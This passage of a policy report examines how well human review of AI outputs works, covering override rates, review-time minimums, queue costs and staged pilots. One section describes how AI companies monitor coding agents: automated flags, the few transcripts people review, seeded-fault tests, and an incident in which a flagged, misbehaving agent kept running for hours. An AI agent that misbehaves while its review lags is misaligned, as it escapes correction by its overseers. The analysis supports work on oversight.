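In a conference abstract, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that professionals followed 55 per cent of an AI's recommendations, whether or not it was biased. Choosing between two applicants by coin toss would match the recommendation about half the time. An agency that judged oversight by the override rate might have thought these professionals were doing well, even though they gave no protection against the AI's bias.

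The researchers did not vary how long people had, so the experiment can't rule out some benefit from extra time. But the screen already showed the bias, and a ten-minute lock would not have changed any incentive people had to follow the generic AI. In tests on the applicants' data, the generic AI was right about 91 to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 84.5 per cent for the fair AI.

The researchers also held interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals who volunteered. The participants put the company's interests first when these conflicted with fairness, although such a small, self-selected group may not be typical. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the research centre's own summary, recommends such guidance and suggests giving decision-makers data on their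 performance and possible biases. An employer could collect those data through a form of seeding in which reviewers see pairs of applicants who differ only in gender or nationality.

### Review time as a sign of strain

The queue is more extreme at AI companies. They use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to write most of their code and do much of their research. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time. Automated monitors check the agents' activity on the company's most-used internal platform and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. People review about 50 of those. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from such figures that people review no more than about one transcript in a million.

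If a person had to spend ten minutes on each flagged transcript, Anthropic would need about 480 full-time reviewers. Applying the same rule to every transcript would require at least 240,000 reviewers. A minimum review time can keep the 50 reviews that take place from being rushed, but it doesn't increase the number of transcripts that people review.

The people who direct coding agents are also under pressure to be quick. Anthropic has reported that its agents' sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input, so slow approvals visibly hold up the work. Companies have acknowledged that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Apollo Research has inserted faults into real agent sessions to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review the work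 after the monitors do.

They propose that companies report two measures to the government. One is the share of seeded flaws that get past both monitors and people. The other is "time-to-review-and-patch", which adds up the time from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to the start of human review, and from the review to a fix. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run did not end until two and a half hours after that.

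For this measure, a longer time is worse. Hurried reviews by doctors hurt Cigna patients, but an AI agent that is already misbehaving can continue while a person reviews the case. A minimum review time would have made the OpenAI incident worse if it had delayed the shutdown. A minimum would do less harm if the company paused the agent before reviewing the case, because the reviewer could then take as long as she needed.

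Pistillo and colleagues want governments to treat a sudden rise in time-to-review-and-patch as a warning. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. The researchers concede that a company could review faster in an emergency, though perhaps not fast enough. A company could also shorten its reported time by letting AI resolve the flags, so the researchers recommend reporting those cases separately. The reported time would also fall if reviewers skimmed the flags, which is a good reason to publish the results of seeded tests alongside it.

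Ghanem proposes tracking the length of the queue and comparing the median review time with the decision window, the time available before someone has to act. If a competent reviewer needs longer than the window allows, he argues, the organisation shouldn't pretend that a person is approving each action. It should either let the machine act within preset limits, with a person able to stop it, or not automate the action at all.

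In Nevada, a referee has 30 days after a hearing to issue a decision, which is ample time for a single case. But if each review takes half an hour, she can finish about 300 in that time. If 600 drafts are waiting, she must miss deadlines or halve her review time. A drop in median review time as the queue grows would reveal the problem before any claimant appealed.

Ghanem's article reports no experiment, so how well these measures predict missed errors is still unknown. The median can also hide very short reviews. If 51 per cent of reviews take half an hour and the other 49 per cent take five seconds, the median is still half an hour. A fall in the median from 30 minutes to 15 may only mean that referees have learned where to look. If they still catch 80 per cent of seeded errors, the agency has no reason to slow them down, but if the catch rate has dropped to 40 per cent, it needs more referees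 or fewer drafts.

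## Costs of imposed review time, and alternatives to it

Longer reviews cost money because they require more reviewers. If an agency handles 1,000 cases a day and spends 30 seconds on each, it needs about eight hours of review time a day, or two reviewers working seven-hour shifts. At five minutes per case, it needs about 83 hours, or 12 reviewers.

The increase is smaller if some reviews are already long. Suppose half of the 1,000 reviews take 30 seconds and half take six minutes. A five-minute minimum lengthens only the short ones, so the total goes from 54 to 92 hours. If the agency doesn't pay for those extra hours, cases pile up.

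### How a small delay grows in a queue

Suppose ten cases an hour reach a reviewer who can handle 12. She has some time to spare, but a queue still forms because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. In the standard model of a queue with one server, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is

1 / (capacity − arrivals) = 1 / (12 − 10) = half an hour.

If each review takes 10 per cent longer, five and a half minutes instead of five, her capacity falls to 10.91 cases an hour. The average time for a case, including waiting, rises by 36 minutes to 1 / (10.91 − 10) hours, or 66 minutes. If reviews take 20 per cent longer, she can handle only ten cases an hour, the same number that arrive, and the queue keeps growing.

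The model slightly overstates the effect of a minimum review time. It assumes that review lengths vary widely, but a minimum reduces that variation by removing the shortest reviews, which shortens the queue. If a minimum of about 2.4 minutes caused the 10 per cent increase, the average case would take 57 minutes, still almost twice as long as before.

A second reviewer would cut the average to about seven minutes, but each reviewer would have nothing to review for more than half the day, which few managers would accept. Reviewers who are busy all day are probably also the most likely to rush, so the offices that seem to need a minimum review time most would also have the largest increases in their queues.

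A backlog can also make decisions worse. *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) reports that the US Patent Office grants more patents when its backlog grows and money is short. Granting a patent closes the file, but an applicant who is refused can apply again, and these repeat applications made up over 40 per cent of the backlog. In a benefits office, a lock that creates a backlog could likewise increase the pressure to sign drafts once the lock opens.

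### Who waits

Claimants bear most of the delay. If the agency with 1,000 cases a day introduced a five-minute minimum review but kept its two reviewers, it could decide only 168 cases a day. After 20 working days, more than 16,000 cases would be waiting, and a new claimant would wait nearly 100 working days for a decision.

Waits of that length do serious harm. The GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in 2020 that about 110,000 people had died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on a disability-benefit appeal. Many applicants were already very ill, so the figure doesn't show that waiting killed them. *Does Delay Cause Decay?* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2015) provides better evidence of cause and effect. The Social Security Administration assigns disability claims to examiners more or less at random, and some examiners are slower than others. Applicants who got a slow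 examiner worked and earned less for years afterwards. People can do little paid work while they wait for a disability decision, and it seems to be hard to return to work after a long absence.

An agency that sets a minimum review time only for draft refusals could assign approvals to separate staff, so that claimants whose claims are approved don't have to wait for their money behind the longer reviews.

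### How a minimum can fail

Even an agency that hires enough reviewers may gain little if they let the review period pass without reading the cases. The evidence for this comes from other tasks. In the essay experiment, for example, some people had written nothing by the end of the delay. Reviewers have more responsibility than those participants did, but also more distractions, such as email.

An employer might also avoid the rule by reviewing only the decisions that people contest, as UK law now often allows. If people contest 5 per cent of 1,000 refusals and each review takes half an hour, the employer needs 25 hours of staff time, compared with 83 hours under a five-minute minimum for every refusal. This is a prediction based only on employers' incentives. An insurer like Cigna might instead go back to paying small claims without review.

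Unless the agency adds staff, a minimum review time can also take time away from hard cases. Suppose a referee has 420 minutes for 30 cases. If 20 are easy and take three minutes each, she has 36 minutes for each of the ten hard ones. With a ten-minute minimum per case, the easy cases take 200 minutes, and she has only 22 minutes for each hard one. That loss could matter, since the patent records suggest that examiners with less time per application granted more bad patents.

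The last problem is that a minimum review time could make it easier to blame reviewers for an algorithm's harms. Green argues that human oversight policies let vendors and agencies shift accountability for these harms onto low-level staff. Something similar happened after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the employee whose job was to watch the road pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. With a minimum review time, the log would show that the referee had ten minutes and signed anyway, but not whether the missing page was in her file.

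### Whether longer review pays for itself

The most detailed attempt to estimate the cost of extra review time again concerns patents. Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, argued that the office was right to examine applications quickly because few patents are ever licensed or reach a court, so society does better to examine those few closely in litigation than to pay to examine every application for longer.

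Lemley had to guess most of the numbers. Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, replaced the guesses with estimates from 3.9 million applications and reached the opposite conclusion. Lemley had assumed that doubling examiners' time would reduce both the number of patents and the cost of litigation by 10 per cent. They put the reductions at 27 and 44 per cent. These are their estimates of the yearly costs and savings from doubling the time:

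| | Cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners' pay and other staff costs | $660 million | – |
| Fewer lawsuits over patents | – | $491 million |
| Fewer challenges before the Patent Office's own board | – | $112 million |
| Lower attorney fees for applicants | – | $301 million |
| Total | $660 million | $904 million |

The first two savings add up to $603 million, so they don't cover the cost. The conclusion therefore depends on the saving in attorney fees. Frakes and Wasserman expect these fees to fall because careful examiners and applicants would need 0.56 fewer rounds of argument per application. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, asks whether more time would have this effect. According to *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), published on the patent-law site IPWatchdog, Frakes and Wasserman themselves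 heavily discounted this saving.

The plan needs only about a fifth of the fee saving to break even. That figure assumes a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, which Frakes and Wasserman applied to future savings because the avoided lawsuits would have come years later. At their alternative rate of 7 per cent, avoiding lawsuits and board challenges saves only $502 million, and the plan needs just over half of the fee saving to break even.

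Gene Quinn, the patent attorney who founded IPWatchdog, doesn't object to giving examiners more time but thinks the estimate ignores how the patent office works. The office already struggles to hire and keep good people, and Quinn doubts that examiners would find the best earlier documents even with twice the hours. A company fighting a lawsuit may spend $1 million looking for them. An agency that suddenly needed 12 reviewers instead of two would have the same hiring problem.

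It is also uncertain whether the effects of promotions carry over to a general increase in time. Examiners at grade GS-14, who handle 59 per cent of cases, have about half the hours of those at GS-7 for the same kind of application, so doubling their time would give them about as much as GS-7 examiners already have. But doubling the time of junior examiners would give them more than anyone in the data had.

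The calculation also omits the higher prices that consumers pay because of invalid patents, which would strengthen the case for more time, and the good inventions that more thorough examiners might wrongly refuse, which would weaken it.

Lemley's argument is weaker for benefit claims than for patents because it relies on later challenges to correct the errors that matter. A company that could lose millions from a bad patent has a strong reason to go to court, but a wrongly refused claimant may not appeal even if they need the money badly. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of its patients to appeal.

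The same calculation can be roughly applied to an agency with 1,000 cases a day. Increasing review time from 30 seconds to five minutes per case would take 75 more hours a day, which would cost $4,500 at $60 an hour. If the extra time raised the share of wrong drafts that reviewers overturn from 30 to 50 per cent, the benefit would depend on how many drafts were wrong. If a tenth were wrong, the agency would catch 20 more errors a day at $225 each, which looks cheap compared with twenty weeks of lost benefits. If only 1 per cent were wrong, it would catch two more at $2,250 each. If, in that second case, reviewers also wrongly overturned an extra 3 per cent of correct drafts, they would add about 30 errors a day, so the agency would spend $4,500 a day and make about 28 more errors overall.

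### When the AI is better than its reviewers

Medicine may already have a system of this kind. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, which works through simulated cases by asking for information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

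If physicians who diagnose at this level replaced the AI's answer with their own whenever they disagreed, accuracy would fall from 83 to 36 per cent. More time to form an opinion would help only if they also learned when to defer to the AI. If the AI's mistakes and the physicians' were independent, physicians would know the right diagnosis in 36 per cent of the cases the AI got wrong, or about six of every 100 cases overall. Overriding the AI in only those six cases would raise accuracy to 89 per cent. The true ceiling is probably lower, because the cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be hard for people too.

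Those six points are also easy to lose. At the override rates in the earlier example, the break-even accuracy was about 87 per cent. A longer review would therefore still be worthwhile with an AI that is right 83 per cent of the time, since it would correct another 3.4 cases in every 100 and introduce errors in 2.5. But the example concerned yes-or-no decisions. A physician who correctly rejects one diagnosis can replace it with another wrong one. If half of the additional corrections went wrong in this way, the gain would shrink from 3.4 points to 1.7, which is less than the 2.5 points lost.

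The physicians in this study never saw the AI's answers, so none of this shows that they would be poor reviewers of it. Thinking of a rare disease unaided is often harder than checking whether a suggested one fits the blood tests. A physician who would never have thought of the diagnosis might still notice that the patient lacks its main symptom. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) also notes that the physicians were generalists, not specialists working together. The simulation didn't measure whether patients would have recovered.

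Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the AI's assessments of real patients with physicians' assessments. Because the physicians will work independently, the study won't test how well they review the AI's diagnoses. To test that, the hospital would have to give physicians the AI's diagnosis, vary how long they had to check it, and count both the errors they corrected and those they introduced.

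The physicians did much better when they could look things up, and this gap between 22 and 36 per cent may be the most useful result for designing reviews. A reviewer checking a system that draws on more knowledge than she has may gain more from sources she can consult than from ten minutes with only the file.

### Other ways to spend reviewers' time

The table below shows how many hours the main alternatives might take at the agency with 1,000 cases a day. The hours depend on the assumptions in the first column, and most of the evidence comes from work that doesn't involve AI outputs.

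| Arrangement | Reviewer-hours a day | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute minimum for every case | 83 | Trials of longer colonoscopies found more growths, but hospital rules had mixed results |
| Ten minutes for the 200 riskiest cases, 30 seconds for the rest | 40 | No clear gain in overall accuracy when people judged students' results |
| Cap of 84 cases per seven-hour shift | 83 | US decisions on drug patents seem to have improved after examiners got two more hours |
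| Two reviewers for every case, five minutes each | 167 | A second observer raised the odds of finding a growth by 25 per cent |
| Audit of 50 random cases, 20 minutes each | 17 | Report cards for doctors raised the odds of finding a growth by 28 per cent |
| Every case at first, then only the audit | 83, later 17 | Utah's pilot began in October 2026 |

Scaling review time to risk saves more hours than any other design in which reviewers still look at every case, but it depends on knowing which cases are risky. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 drafts are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors in ten minutes and 10 per cent in 30 seconds. If 60 of the wrong drafts are among the 200 that get ten minutes, reviewers catch 52 errors. If the risk score is no better than chance, they catch 24. An agency can also define risk by the harm an error would do, which is easier to know in advance.

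Reviewers could also spend their time on the riskiest parts of each case. When Tan and colleagues tested this on conference papers, the best rule chose the same three aspects for every paper. Choosing the aspects on which people and the AI disagreed most worked substantially worse. If the same is true of benefit claims, an agency might get much of the gain from a short fixed checklist. For example, the referee could check both sides' testimony for why the claimant left her job.

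A workload cap costs as much as a uniform minimum when both allow five minutes per case, but it lets referees decide how to divide the time between cases. It doesn't stop a referee from signing all 84 drafts in the first hour. A cap suits offices where quotas make referees rush, but it needs to be combined with another measure where referees trust the software.

Having two people review every draft is the most expensive option, so an agency could use a second reviewer only for refusals. If 300 of the 1,000 drafts are refusals, the second review adds 25 hours to the first reviewer's 83, instead of another 83.

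Audits take little staff time because most cases go out unchecked. They are good at finding recurring faults but do little to protect any particular claimant. If an agency produces 1,000 drafts a day and 10 per cent are wrong, a daily audit of 50 will include about five of the 100 errors, and the other 95 will reach claimants. After a month, however, the agency will have examined 1,000 cases and will know its error rate to within about two percentage points. It may also have noticed that the tool keeps citing the wrong law.

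### Utah's staged review

Utah has combined several of these arrangements for Nolla Health, a company whose AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. The app analyses photographs of the patient's face together with their medical history, and refers severe or complex cases to a human doctor. Doctors are involved in the first 100 prescriptions before the AI starts issuing them by itself. They then review each prescription after the AI issues it, up to the 500th, and check only a sample from then on (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

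The service's low price explains why the company would want to reach the last stage. Subscriptions start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a five-minute review costs $12.50, or about two and a half months of subscription fees. With a permanent five-minute minimum, the company probably couldn't keep offering the service at that price.

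One hundred prescriptions may be too few to reveal rare mistakes. If the AI made a serious error in 1 per cent of cases, there would be a 37 per cent chance that the first 100 contained none, and a doctor could miss any that did occur. The chance of no errors in the first 500 would be below 1 per cent. The second stage is therefore more informative, but doctors then review prescriptions only after patients have received them. That seems acceptable for an acne cream, which a patient can stop using. It would be much harder to accept for a benefit refusal that causes someone to lose their home, and impossible to accept for the bombing decisions that the Israeli officers described.

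The stages that Sunil describes depend on the number of prescriptions. An agency copying the idea could also require a low error rate before loosening the checks, and return to full review whenever the vendor changed the software. It could learn more by assigning cases at random to different levels of review. Jotwell criticises the Patent Office for running pilot programmes to improve examination without randomising the applicants who wanted to join, which makes the results hard to evaluate.

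Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said that Utah, in an earlier pilot on prescription renewals, had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. Sunil reports that Bressman and other experts don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but want such systems to meet standards comparable to those for doctors, who have to prove their competence before they treat patients alone.

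### Justifying the system before anyone uses it

Green proposes a similar sequence for government algorithms. An agency would first explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, fits the decision badly or is untrustworthy, the agency shouldn't use it, even with a human reviewer. The agency would also have to present evidence that its planned form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then publish the explanation and evidence, and could start using the system only after public review and approval.

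Cost is part of the argument for this approach. Suppose a fault in the tool causes errors in 5 per cent of the 1,000 drafts it produces each day. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of those errors still miss ten a day, and the agency pays for their time for as long as it uses the tool. If the agency finds the fault before launch, it pays for one repair. Nevada's tests on old appeals were useful in this way.

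Green's rule would also apply to a mandatory review period. To require referees to take at least ten minutes, Nevada would have to show that referees who take ten minutes catch more of the tool's errors than those who take two. A trial with seeded errors could provide that evidence within weeks.

One objection is that individual errors still need catching. A tool that is right 98 per cent of the time might deserve approval but would still produce 20 wrong drafts in every 1,000. Approval doesn't identify those drafts or help the claimant whose case depends on page 14. Part of Green's own argument supports this objection. He notes that algorithms follow predetermined rules and can't adapt to unusual circumstances, and that people expect government decisions to take account of their own circumstances, which somebody has to read the file to find out.

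Green accepts some of this. He doesn't want governments to rely on algorithms alone, and his scheme would let an agency keep its reviewers if it had evidence that they helped. He and supporters of a review period disagree about agencies that lack this evidence. Supporters would let these agencies use the tool and give reviewers more time as a precaution. Green would not let them use it yet. Under his scheme, Nevada would keep the three-hour process until the department had run its trial, and claimants would wait longer for their rulings in the meantime.
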